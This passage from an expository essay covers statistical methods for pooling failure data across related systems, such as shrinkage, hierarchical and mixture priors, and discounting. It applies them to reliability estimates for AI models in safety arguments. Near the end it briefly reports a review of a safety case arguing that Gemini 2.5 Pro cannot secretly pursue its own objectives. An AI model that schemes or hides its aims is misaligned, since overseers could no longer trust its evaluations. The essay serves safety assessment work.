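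People who assess safety-critical software do not worry equally about the two errors. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that a prior that misrepresents the assessor's beliefs can make an assessment overly pessimistic or "dangerously optimistic". *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) considers a collection of possible analyses and finds the lowest probability of failure-free operation that any of them gives.

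False alarms can still do harm. Rejecting a safe model may leave its users with an older one that fails more often, and in medicine a false alarm can keep patients from getting a drug that works.

### Checking pooled estimates against fifteen later years

Few studies test pooled failure rates against later data. Andrei Gribok, Vivek Agarwal and Vaibhav Yadav of Idaho National Laboratory did so for U.S. nuclear plants in *Performance of empirical Bayes estimation techniques used in probabilistic risk assessment*. For five types of component, they used data from 1998 to 2000 to estimate how often each plant's components failed while running. They then compared the estimates with each plant's own rate from 2001 to 2015, which they treated as the true rate.

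Of the nine methods the researchers tried, three had the lowest error across all plants: a nonparametric empirical Bayes method, an estimator based on the work of Charles Stein, and the plain industry average. Their error was sometimes about half that of using each plant's own record alone. The success of the industry average surprised the researchers, because a statistical test had firmly rejected the idea that all plants had the same rate.

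The total hides many plants for which pooling did worse. The table compares the nonparametric method with the plant's own record.

| Component | Plants | Plants where pooling did worse | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accumulators | 34 | 13 | 38% |
| Air handling units | 34 | 14 | 41% |
| Chillers | 22 | 3 | 14% |
| Motor-driven compressors | 29 | 12 | 41% |
| Motor-driven pumps | 99 | 33 | 33% |

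Pooling did worse in 75 of the 218 cases. Gribok and colleagues add that the loss can be particularly severe for plants with an unusually high number of failures, where an error means false reassurance. They see no way to know beforehand for which plants pooling will do worse.

The slides for their talk, also called *Performance of empirical Bayes estimation techniques used in probabilistic risk assessment*, list the pump records of five plants, given here in failures per million hours.

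| Plant | 1998–2000 | 2001–2015 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plant 1 | 36.4 | 7.4 |
| Plant 2 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Plant 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Plant 94 | 29.6 | 4.4 |
| Plant 95 | 21.5 | 4.9 |
| All plants | 5.9 | 3.3 |

The three plants with bad early records all had much lower rates later. For them and Plant 2, the early industry average of 5.9 was a far better forecast than the plant's own record. The industry had only 55 pump failures in those three years, so a plant could easily have a terrible or perfect record by chance.

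The count of 33 pump plants where pooling gave a worse estimate may overstate the harm. Plant 3, for example, had no failures in either period, so its own early estimate of zero counts as exactly right and any pooled estimate counts as worse. The slides give the count as 33 in one place and 38 in another, and only 13 of the 38 plants had non-zero rates. Most of the losses on pumps were therefore probably slight overestimates of the failure rate.

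The later records are also a rough guide to the plants' true failure rates, because they contain only 168 pump failures, fewer than two per plant, and the industry's rate fell by more than 40% between the two periods. The study supports pooling for a regulator who cares about the whole industry, but it gives much weaker support for pooling at a single plant with a bad record. It counts the plants where pooling did worse without reporting by how much, so it can't show how bad the worst errors were.

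### A gain for the group guarantees nothing for one member

In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved a theorem that surprised statisticians. Suppose there are n unknown quantities, at least three of them, and a single measurement of each, with independent normal errors of variance 1. Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, gives the simplest version of their rule, which multiplies every measurement by

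1 − (n − 2)/S,

where S is the sum of the squared measurements. The expected total squared error is always lower than if the statistician had taken the measurements at face value, whatever the unknown quantities are. They don't even have to be related.

The guarantee covers the total only. To see what happens to one member, suppose an analyst pulls each system's own estimate x towards the group's mean m, keeping a fraction w of the difference, so that the new estimate is m + w(x − m). Let v be the variance of x due to chance, and d the distance of the system's true value from m. The expected squared error of the new estimate is

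w²v + (1 − w)²d².

The first term is the chance error, which shrinkage reduces, and the second is the bias it adds. If the true values vary across the group with variance A, the best choice of w is A/(A + v), which gives an average error over the group of Av/(A + v). This is always less than v, but for any system with d² greater than 2A + v, the shrunken estimate is worse than the system's own.

If the true values are normally distributed, at most 16% of systems are that far out. For failure rates, these include the most dangerous systems in the group, and shrinkage makes those look safer. This happens even when the judgement of exchangeability is correct. If the target doesn't belong to the group, its true value can be any distance from the mean, so with w fixed the error has no limit.

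Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, illustrated the result with baseball. They used the batting averages (hits divided by official attempts) of 18 players after 45 attempts each to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Shrinking the averages towards the group's mean cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the estimates for 15 of the 18 players.

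One of the three others was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included as a test because he was an unusually good hitter. He had hit .400 at that point, shrinkage reduced this to .290, and he went on to hit .346. The two estimates missed by almost the same amount, .054 and .056. That is about what the formula predicts, since on their scale he was 1.18 standard deviations of chance error from the group's mean and the break-even distance was 1.24. They already knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was exceptional, so a label-swap test would have separated him from the others before the season began.

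Efron and Morris also calculated how much pooling can harm the estimate for a single member. In a group of k, the pooled estimate for one member can have an expected squared error up to about k/4 times that of the estimate from its own data alone. For the 18 batters, the maximum was 4.6 times. Adding systems to a group can therefore increase the possible harm to one that doesn't fit. Efron and Morris proposed a version of the method that limits how far pooling can move any estimate, but it gives up some of the total gain.

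The theorem does not fully carry over to failure counts. According to Efron, attempts to extend it to Poisson data gave encouraging results for large samples but no guarantee of the same kind. An early report on nuclear plant data, *Application of Stein and related parametric empirical Bayes estimators*, found that a method of this type could do significantly better than separate estimates, provided that the errors for the individual rates can be combined in one measure of loss or the rates share a family of priors. A national regulator might accept that condition, but people who live beside one plant have less reason to.

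Squared error also treats overestimates and underestimates alike. In the example with 2 failures in 100 runs, if the true rate is 0.02, the typical error (the root of the expected squared error) is 0.014 for the target's own record and 0.017 for the pooled estimate with a spread of 0.5. The pooled estimate is only slightly worse by this measure, but nearly all of its error comes from underestimating the failure rate, which is the more dangerous mistake. An estimate from the target's own record can also be too low, because a system with a rate of 0.02 has a 14% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure.

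### Drugs that work for some tumours

Cancer researchers have studied this problem thoroughly because of basket trials, which give one drug to patients who have different types of tumour but share a genetic change. Each tumour type has few patients, so researchers want to pool the types, but the drug may shrink tumours in the lung and do nothing in the bowel. A false positive means declaring the drug effective for a type that doesn't respond, which corresponds to false reassurance about a dangerous system.

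Hierarchical models are meant to estimate from the data how similar the types are and adjust the pooling to match. Freidlin and Korn (2013), in *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials*, found in simulations that this did not work well, because the results of a trial appeared to contain too little information to show whether pooling was appropriate. They thought simple pooling might still be useful when there was a strong reason to expect the drug to work equally well in all the types.

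Chu and Yuan (2018), in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*, simulated trials with four tumour types and up to 30 patients in each. They set the threshold for success so that, if the drug worked for no type, each type would have a 10% chance of a false positive. When the drug worked for three types, the chance of a false positive for the fourth was 10% with separate analyses and 55% with a standard hierarchical model. Using a different hyperprior in the hierarchical model reduced that chance only to 49%.

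One explanation for the failure of pooling here is the small number of tumour types. The spread between types has to be estimated from only four types, however many patients each one has, just as five related models provide only five draws of a failure rate. But this can't be the whole explanation, because shrinkage would pull the non-responding type towards the others even if the analyst knew the spread exactly.

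*Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) shows how the errors change with the make-up of the group. It simulated six tumour types, with a response rate of 40% where the drug worked and 20% where it didn't. The table gives average results over the relevant types.

| Types that respond | False positives, separate | False positives, hierarchical | Drug detected where it works, separate | Drug detected where it works, hierarchical |
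| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 6 | 10% | 19% | 82% | 71% |
| 2 of 6 | 10% | 26% | 81% | 83% |
| 3 of 6 | 10% | 36% | 81% | 90% |
| 4 of 6 | 10% | 46% | 82% | 94% |
| 5 of 6 | 10% | 63% | 82% | 97% |

Pooling is most likely to produce a false positive for a type that does not respond to the drug when all the other types do. The equivalent for failure data is a single dangerous model in a family with an excellent record, where nobody would be looking for it. When only one type responds, pooling makes false negatives as well as false positives more likely, because it also hides the one type for which the drug works.

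Three methods designed to pool more cautiously did better. When five types responded, their false-positive rates were between 26% and 34%, still well above 10%, and they detected the drug's effect in about 90% of the types for which it worked.

These are simulations, with response rates far higher than the failure rates that matter for most AI systems. A few dozen patients provide some information about a type with a 20% response rate, but a few dozen runs provide almost none about a failure rate of 0.002, so the group would probably have more influence on the estimate for an AI system with a short record.

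Sauer, Ritz and Kieser (2026), in *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials*, show that the right amount of pooling depends on how one weighs missed detections against false positives. They tuned a single trial design with twelve scoring rules, each of which balanced correct detections and false positives differently. For a trial with three tumour types, two of the rules led to no pooling, while three others led to false-positive rates that the researchers considered too high. They also give a counterexample to the idea that one test could be best in every situation.

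An analyst who chooses a spread for failure rates makes the same trade-off, often without stating it. Chu and Yuan mention a common worry that researchers could choose the degree of pooling to get the result they want. In a safety argument, the analyst may work for the company that wants to release the system.

### Near-copies counted as independent

Analysts can also be wrong about how much evidence the group provides. Suppose log failure rates have a standard deviation of 1 across all models and a correlation of 0.8 between models in the same family. An analyst knows the rates of twelve models, all fine-tuned from the same base weights, and wants to forecast the rate of a target model from another family.

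The twelve models differ with a standard deviation of only about 0.45. If the analyst treats them as independent, the 95% interval for the average rate of models in general extends a factor of 1.3 above and below the estimate. The correct factor is 5.9, because the twelve are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models.

This mistake also pulls the target's estimate too strongly toward the group average, because the near-copies make systems in general look more alike than they are. As a rough illustration, the analyst in the example with 2 failures in 100 runs might use a spread of 0.45 when the true spread is 1. The target's estimate then drops from 0.005 to 0.0027 and its upper bound from 0.0105 to 0.0046, so the system appears to meet the limit of 0.01 comfortably. If the family had a shared defect instead, the same mistake would produce a confident false alarm about an unrelated target.

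Dependence often distorts the stated precision more than the estimate. In a study of 6,033 genes, for example, Efron thinks the measurements are unlikely to be independent. He expects his estimate of a gene's effect to remain broadly valid, but warns that its standard error is probably too small.

### Ignoring a sibling's failure

An analyst who distrusts pooling could use only the target system's record, but that can make estimates less accurate and real effects harder to detect. On their early records alone, Plants 1, 94 and 95 in the nuclear data would have looked between four and seven times as dangerous as they turned out to be. In Chu and Yuan's cancer simulations, when the drug worked for all four tumour types, separate analyses detected it 72% of the time and the hierarchical model 97%.

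Refusing to pool can also cause false reassurance, because it ignores failures in related systems. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a set of base weights has a 10% chance of containing a defect that makes every model built from it fail at a rate of 0.002 per run. If the base is sound, fine-tuning gives a model the same defect 5% of the time. A model without the defect never fails. If a target model has completed 1,000 clean runs, the chance that it has the defect is about 2%, based on its own record alone.

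Then a sibling built from the same base weights fails at least once in its own 1,000 runs. The sibling may have picked up the defect in fine-tuning, but the chance that the target has it still rises to 24%, and the target's estimated failure rate rises elevenfold, to about 0.0005. An analyst who looks only at the target's record would still put the chance that it has the defect at 2%.

Medical devices provide some evidence that such warnings are real. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration can clear a new device if it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites research in which 4.3% of devices cleared this way relied on an earlier device that was under recall at the time. New devices whose predecessors had been recalled were also more likely to be recalled. Part of this association may arise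 because some kinds of device are riskier than others, but a predecessor's recall would still help a regulator decide which new devices to examine closely.

The most misleading practice is to pool only when the related systems did well. A developer who dropped the three worst of the six invented models as "not comparable" would cut the pooled upper bound from 0.0028 to 0.0016. An analyst who excluded the same three because they could run commands and the target could not would report the same bound, so the bound alone doesn't show why the models were excluded.

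## Checking the judgement and limiting the harm if it fails

An analyst who pools failure data can check the failure counts for evidence against pooling, and can choose a statistical model that does less harm if pooling is wrong. The usual checks are to test whether all the systems have the same failure rate, compare the counts with the fitted model's predictions, and predict each system's count from the others'. With five or six systems, all three can miss a serious departure from exchangeability.

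### Testing for equal rates

The five related models had 2, 3, 1, 4 and 0 failures in 1,000 runs each. If they all had the same failure rate, the expected count would be 2 for each. The chi-square test squares each difference from the expected count, divides by that count and adds the results, which gives (0 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 4)/2 = 5.0. If the rates are equal, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of models. The probability of a value of 5.0 or more is then about 0.29, so the test does not reject equal rates.

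The guidance for RADS, a reliability-data tool from Idaho National Laboratory, recommends looking at each system's contribution to the chi-square statistic as well as the total. RADS displays the square root of each contribution, with a plus sign if the system failed more often than expected and a minus sign if less often. The model with 4 failures would show +1.4 and the model with none −1.4. The chi-square approximation is meant for large samples. Counting every way that ten failures could fall on five equally reliable models gives a p-value of 0.36, compared with 0.29 from the approximation.

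Neither figure is much evidence that the rates are equal. If the five models have ten failures between them and their true rates vary with a spread of 1, the test rejects equal rates at the 5% level only 42% of the time. With a spread of 0.5, it does so only 14% of the time. The target's estimated rate was 0.0020 with no spread and 0.0007 with a spread of 1, so the test will often miss a difference that changes the estimate about threefold.

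Some analysts use such a test to decide whether to pool. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) gives an example in which 12 of 40 adults have responded to a drug and researchers then give it to 40 children. The researchers pool the two groups unless a test finds a difference in response rates at the 20% significance level. They would pool if 7 to 18 of the children responded, a response rate of 18% to 45%.

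With a lot of data, the test has the opposite problem, because it can reject equal rates when the differences are too small to make pooling harmful. In *Performance of empirical Bayes estimation techniques used in probabilistic risk assessment*, the test rejected equal rates for the nuclear plants, but the industry average still forecast later failures well.

The test also doesn't check exchangeability. Partial pooling allows unequal rates, so rejecting equal rates doesn't count against it. Shuffling the five counts among the five models would leave the statistic at 5.0, so the test gives no reason to treat any particular model differently from the others.

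A test that uses the labels needs a covariate that the analyst chose before seeing the counts. Suppose the analyst predicted that models able to run commands would fail more often, and the three models with command access had the three highest counts, 2, 3 and 4. If the five models are exchangeable, each of the ten possible groups of three is equally likely to have the highest counts, so the p-value is 1 in 10 even though the result fits the prediction as well as possible. No yes-or-no covariate can reach the 5% level with five systems. Release order could, because there are 120 possible orders, but only if the failures followed it almost perfectly.

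### Comparing the counts with the model's predictions

An analyst using partial pooling can check the fitted model against data simulated from it. The analyst draws a rate for each system from the fitted distribution, draws a failure count from each rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst then checks where the observed data fall among the simulated sets on features that matter for the decision, such as the largest count or the number of systems with no failures.

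For a gamma distribution the probabilities have a simple formula, so simulation isn't necessary. With a mean of 0.002 and a spread of 0.5, a model has a 20% chance of no failures in 1,000 runs and a 17% chance of four or more. The chance that at least one of five models has four or more is 61%. With a spread of 1 it is 67%, so the largest observed count fits both spreads. A spread of 2 fits slightly less well. With that spread, 58% of models would have no failures in 1,000 runs, and the chance that at most one of the five has none, as observed, is about 11%.

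This check tends to be lenient because the analyst normally compares the model's predictions with the same counts used to fit it. It can reveal a badly wrong model, but it seldom distinguishes between two plausible ones.

Analysts can also test whether they have chosen the right family of distributions. *A chi-square goodness-of-fit test for non-identically distributed random variables* develops such tests for the gamma and beta distributions when exposure differs between systems, and applies them to nine examples, including losses of feedwater flow in nuclear plants. These tests need a large group of systems, like the hundred or so drive models in the Backblaze data.

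### Predicting each system from the others

A model can appear to fit an unusual system partly because that system's data helped to estimate it. To avoid this, the analyst leaves out one system, fits the model to the rest, and calculates how surprising the omitted system's failure count is under that model.

In the running example, the four models other than the worst had 6 failures in 4,000 runs. With a spread of 0.5, this gives a 9% chance that the worst model fails four or more times in 1,000 runs. The same calculation gives a 14% chance of the result for the model with no failures. Predicting the target from all five related models gives a 20% chance of its 1,000 runs without a failure. None of these results is surprising.

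The target from the previous section, which failed twice in 100 runs, looks odd. If it belonged to a group with a mean of 0.002 and a spread of 0.5, the probability of two or more failures in 100 runs would be only 2%. An analyst who made this check before pooling would have had a good reason to stop. The result doesn't prove that the target is different, because in a group of fifty systems that all belong together, about one will look this odd by chance.

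This is the only one of the three checks that uses the target's own record, so it is the most relevant, but it is also the most limited by a short record. A target with a true rate of 0.02, ten times the group's average, has two or more failures in 100 runs about six times in ten. The other four times, it passes the check and the analyst goes on to pool.

### Letting the target be unlike the others

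The checks can miss a misfit, so the analyst can allow for one in the prior. A mixture prior assigns some probability to the target being like the related systems and the rest to its being unlike them, with a separate distribution for each case.

For example, the analyst might give 0.8 to Gamma(4, 2000), the distribution used above, and 0.2 to Gamma(0.5, 25), which has a mean of 0.02 and a spread of 1.4. Suppose the target then fails twice in 100 runs. The probability of that result is 0.019 if the target is like the others and 0.107 if it isn't. The updated probability that it is unlike them is

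(0.2 × 0.107)/(0.2 × 0.107 + 0.8 × 0.019) = 0.59.

Each part of the mixture also gets the usual gamma-Poisson update. The estimated rate is 6/2,100, or 0.0029, if the target is like the others and 2.5/125, or 0.02, if it isn't. Weighting these by 0.41 and 0.59 gives a combined estimate of 0.013.

| Failures in 100 runs | Probability that the target is unlike the others | Estimate with the mixture | Estimate with Gamma(4, 2000) alone |
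| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.0022 | 0.0019 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.0045 | 0.0024 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.013 | 0.0029 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.026 | 0.0033 |

With two failures, the mixture gives a 46% probability that the rate is above the release limit of 0.01. The probability was about 1 in 30,000 without the mixture, and 92% using only the target's own record.

The mixture helps with a dangerous target once it has started to fail in tests, but does very little for one that has been lucky so far. After 100 clean runs, the probability that the target is unlike the others drops only from 0.2 to 0.12, and the estimate is close to what it would be without the mixture. More clean runs don't settle the question, since the probability never falls below about 0.11 and rises to 0.17 after 1,000 clean runs. It rises because a target can also be unlike the others by being much better.

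The analyst also has to choose the weight, which is the starting probability that the system is unlike the others. If it is 0.05 instead of 0.2, the estimate after two failures is 0.007, and if it is 0.5, the estimate is 0.017. The distribution for the unlike case matters too, and a vaguer one is not safer. A distribution with a mean of 0.2 instead of 0.02 spreads its probability over rates that two failures in 100 runs make very unlikely, so the updated probability that the system is unlike the others is 0.43 instead of 0.59.

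Kopp-Schneider and colleagues credit this kind of prior to Schmidli and colleagues, among others. It protects one new system from the data of the older ones. A related method, which Neuenschwander and colleagues published in 2016, gives every member of the group its own probability of belonging. Statisticians call it EXNEX, short for exchangeable–nonexchangeable. Wojciekowski (2022), in *Reproducing Parts of Neuenschwander et al. (2016)*, shows how to rerun their analysis of a sarcoma trial with an R package. *An adaptive phase II basket trial design* (2017), a set of slides on the same method, gives the model. If θᵢ is the log odds of response for group i, then

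- with probability pᵢ, θᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, which the groups share and the data help to estimate;
- with probability 1 − pᵢ, θᵢ comes from a separate normal distribution whose mean and variance the analyst sets.

The probabilities change as results arrive, so groups that researchers expected to be similar may turn out to differ, and groups they expected to differ may turn out to be similar. The slides also allow for more than one set of exchangeable groups, which would suit AI models from several families. For failure data, the method has an advantage over a mixture on the target alone because a related system with an extreme record can also drop out of the group, and then has less effect on the average and spread used for the target.

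### Heavy-tailed distributions

The analyst can give the group's distribution heavier tails instead of adding a separate distribution for misfits, so that extreme systems are less surprising. The usual choice is Student's t distribution for the log rates in place of the normal.

The reason it works is the way the pull towards the group's average changes with distance. The strength of the pull on a system whose log rate is d away from the centre is the slope of the logarithm of the group's density. For a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, that is d/τ², so the further out a system is, the harder the model pulls it back. For a t distribution with scale τ and ν degrees of freedom, it is

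(ν + 1)d/(ντ² + d²).

With τ = 0.5 and ν = 4, the normal and t distributions pull equally on a system that fails 1.6 times as often as the typical one. The t distribution's pull is strongest at 2.7 times the typical rate and then weakens. At ten times the typical rate, it is a fifth of the normal distribution's, so a system with strong evidence of a high rate largely keeps its own estimate.

The analyst can't tell from five systems how heavy the tails should be, so ν is one more assumption. A t distribution on log rates also has a tail so heavy that the expected rate of a system with no runs is infinite. The analyst can avoid this by capping the rate, for instance at one failure per run, or by working with log odds, since a probability can't exceed 1.

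### Discounting the related data

A more direct protection is to count the related systems' data at less than full value. The power prior does this by raising the likelihood of the related data to a power δ between 0 and 1. For Poisson counts,

(λ^x e^(−λT))^δ = λ^(δx) e^(−λδT),

so x failures in T runs count as δx failures in δT runs. The related models' 10 failures in 5,000 runs become 4 in 2,000 at δ = 0.4 and 1 in 500 at δ = 0.1. If the analyst starts from a prior that adds almost nothing, these discounts give Gamma(4, 2000) and Gamma(1, 500), which are the priors for spreads of 0.5 and 1. Choosing a discount is therefore another way to choose a spread, and just as hard to justify from the counts. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues note that earlier work had shown a similar equivalence between hierarchical models and power priors when there is a single outside source of data.

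Analysts can also choose the discount δ that makes the target's record most probable. In the trial with children, this rule gives the adult data full weight whenever between 9 and 16 of the 40 children respond. With failure counts, one more failure can change δ sharply. Suppose the analyst starts from Gamma(0.5, 25) and adds the discounted data from 5,000 runs of other models. If the target has no failures in 100 runs, δ is 1 and the estimate is 0.0020. With one failure, δ falls to about 0.015 and the estimate rises to 0.008. With two failures, δ is 0 and the estimate is 0.02.

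### The price of strict error control

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues proved that these methods can't provide both the benefits of pooling when the systems are alike and protection when they aren't, if the probability of a false positive must be capped even in the worst case. This cap is a common standard of proof.

In their example, a response rate of 20% or less would make the drug uninteresting. Without the adult data, the researchers declare success if at least 13 of the 40 children respond, which happens 4.3% of the time when the true rate is 20%. With the adult data and the usual 95% threshold for the posterior probability, they need fewer responders. The last column of the table is for a true response rate of 30%, the rate observed in the adults. For the mixture prior, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues write that 12 responders are needed, but the posterior probabilities they list exceed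 95% with 11.

| Use of the adult data | Responders needed | False positives at a 20% response rate | Successes at a 30% response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
| Half weight or hierarchical model | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| Mixture prior or discount set by the data | 11 | 16% | 69% |

Pooling raises both the chance of detecting a drug that works and the false positive rate. If the researchers make the threshold stricter to bring that rate back under 5%, all of these methods require 13 responders again.

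The proof starts from the fact that the adult data are fixed by the time of the new trial, so any method of using them amounts to a rule about which results in the children count as success. For problems of this kind, the most powerful rule at any given false-positive rate is known, and it uses only the children's data. The researchers could have got the 12 and 11 in the table without the adult data by accepting more false positives. An odd borrowing rule can even do worse. One deliberately extreme rule counts 12 responders as success but not 13, 14 or 15, while still controlling the error rate.

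The same argument applies to a release limit. To keep the chance of releasing a target with a failure rate of 0.01 below 5%, a developer who accepts no failures needs 300 clean runs, whatever the related models did. If the developer instead releases any model whose failure rate has less than a 5% probability of exceeding 0.01, the number of runs depends on the prior. With a Gamma(4, 2000) prior, that probability is about 3 in a million before any testing, so the developer would release every target untested, including one with a failure rate of 0.01. The mixture prior requires 25 clean runs, which a target with that failure rate completes 78% of the time.

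Kopp-Schneider and colleagues think researchers who use prior information have to give up strict control of false positives, but they don't conclude that researchers should stop borrowing. If the outside data are reliable and agree with the process behind the new data, the final decision will be wrong less often. They think the question should be whether to trust the prior information. In a later paper, *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025) accept that robust priors limit the worst results but leave a trade-off, and look for a principled way to decide how many extra false positives to allow.

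In a safety argument, pooling can reduce testing only if someone accepts a higher risk of releasing a system that doesn't belong with the others. The developer can defend that risk if the label-swap test and the lineage give good reasons to trust the related data, but can't claim that a mixture prior or an adaptive discount has removed the risk.

Drug regulators have moved towards accepting this trade openly. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is a draft with non-binding recommendations. According to the agency's summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), the draft covers borrowing from earlier trials and between populations within a trial, as well as success criteria and the evaluation of error rates. The law firm Hogan Lovells adds, in *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods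 in drug and biologic trials*, that companies must clearly justify their use of prior data and show that it won't bias the results.

### A replacement believed to be better

An analyst who can't defend exchangeability may still have good reason to think that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) offer a Bayesian method for this situation in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. They note that engineers have long used the failure history of older systems to assess new mechanical ones, but that software makes this harder. Their method uses knowledge of the old system and very little other prior information, and its results are guaranteed to be conservative.

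The guarantee is useful because applying the old system's failure-rate distribution to the new system can underestimate the failure rate, even when the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old system's failure rate is 0.001 with probability 0.9 and 0.1 with probability 0.1. If we use this distribution for the new system, the expected rate after 100 clean runs is 0.001, because a system with a rate of 0.1 would almost certainly have failed. But the redesign may have improved the bad case only from 0.1 to 0.01. A system with a rate of 0.01 has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, so the bad case keeps a probability of 4% and the expected rate is 0.0014. The first estimate is too low because it assumes that any remaining fault would be large enough for the tests to find.

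In a conservative argument, the analyst instead assumes the worst distribution that fits their beliefs. The invented reference model from earlier had 3 failures in 10,000 runs and a 95% upper bound of 0.0008, treated here as a 95% probability that its failure rate is below 0.0008. If the analyst is also 90% sure that the new model is no worse, the probability that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 15%. The new model's failure rate is therefore below 0.0008 with a probability of at least 85%, however the two doubts are related.

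Suppose the new model completes 1,000 clean runs and the developer wants to claim a rate below 0.003. In the least favourable case, the whole 15% of doubt lies at a rate of 0.003, where a clean record has a probability of 5%, and the other 85% lies at 0.0008, where it has a probability of 45%. Updating on the clean record reduces the doubt from 15% to about 2%, so the claim holds with at least 98% probability. No number of clean runs can guarantee a probability above 85% that the rate is below 0.0008, since the doubt could all lie just above that figure.

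This argument relies on the analyst's confidence that the new model is no worse. If that confidence is 50% instead of 90%, the guarantee for 0.003 drops from 98% to 88%. For AI models, the analyst also needs separate evidence for each kind of failure, since GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on one test of misbehaviour and worse on another.

### What a safety argument should record

A reader of a safety argument can't evaluate a pooled estimate without knowing the judgement behind it, and developers don't always state such judgements. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own objectives. The reviewers could not tell whether the "AI model" in the argument included tools, long-term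 memory and guardrails, or which teams would use it and under what oversight.

The reviewers also questioned how long the argument would remain valid. According to the model card, if a model does not reach the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, Google DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test don't reach that capability level either. This applies one model's result to its successors, much as pooling does. The reviewers pointed out that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that would undermine the argument, and recommended that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

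For a pooled failure rate, the record could look like this, using the six invented models and a spread of 0.5.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Systems included | Five models from the same base weights, with 2, 3, 1, 4 and 0 failures in 1,000 runs each |
| Systems left out | Two older models, with their counts and dates |
| Reasons | Same tools, safeguards and test for all five; the older models had no command access |
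| Spread assumed | 0.5, with results for 1 and 2 alongside |
| Estimate without pooling | 0 failures in 1,000 runs, upper bound 0.0030 |
| Pooled estimate | 0.0013, upper bound 0.0026 |
| Event that withdraws the judgement | Five or more failures in the target's next 1,000 runs, or a change to its tools or safeguards |

With the counts for the excluded systems, a reader can add them back and see how much the answer changes, which guards against a developer dropping models with bad records. The reasons should be recorded and dated before anyone sees the target's results. A reason found afterwards may still be good, but the reader should be told that it came later.

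Comparing the estimates with and without pooling shows how much of the claim comes from other systems. In this example, pooling lowers the upper bound only from 0.0030 to 0.0026, so a reader who rejects the related data gets only a slightly higher bound. If all five related models had no recorded failures, much more of the claim would depend on the exchangeability judgement.

The analyst can use the fitted model's predictions to set the withdrawal event. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the probability of five or more failures in the next 1,000 is about 3% under the fitted model in the table, so that result would be strong evidence that the target or the group had changed. Other withdrawal events don't involve the target's counts, such as the discovery that a related model's safeguards were off during its tests, or a new kind of failure in a model from the same base weights. The record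 should also specify who has to act and what happens to the system in the meantime, because the EU's code allows up to six months when a reference model loses its status, and a system that fails five times in 1,000 runs could fail many times before then.
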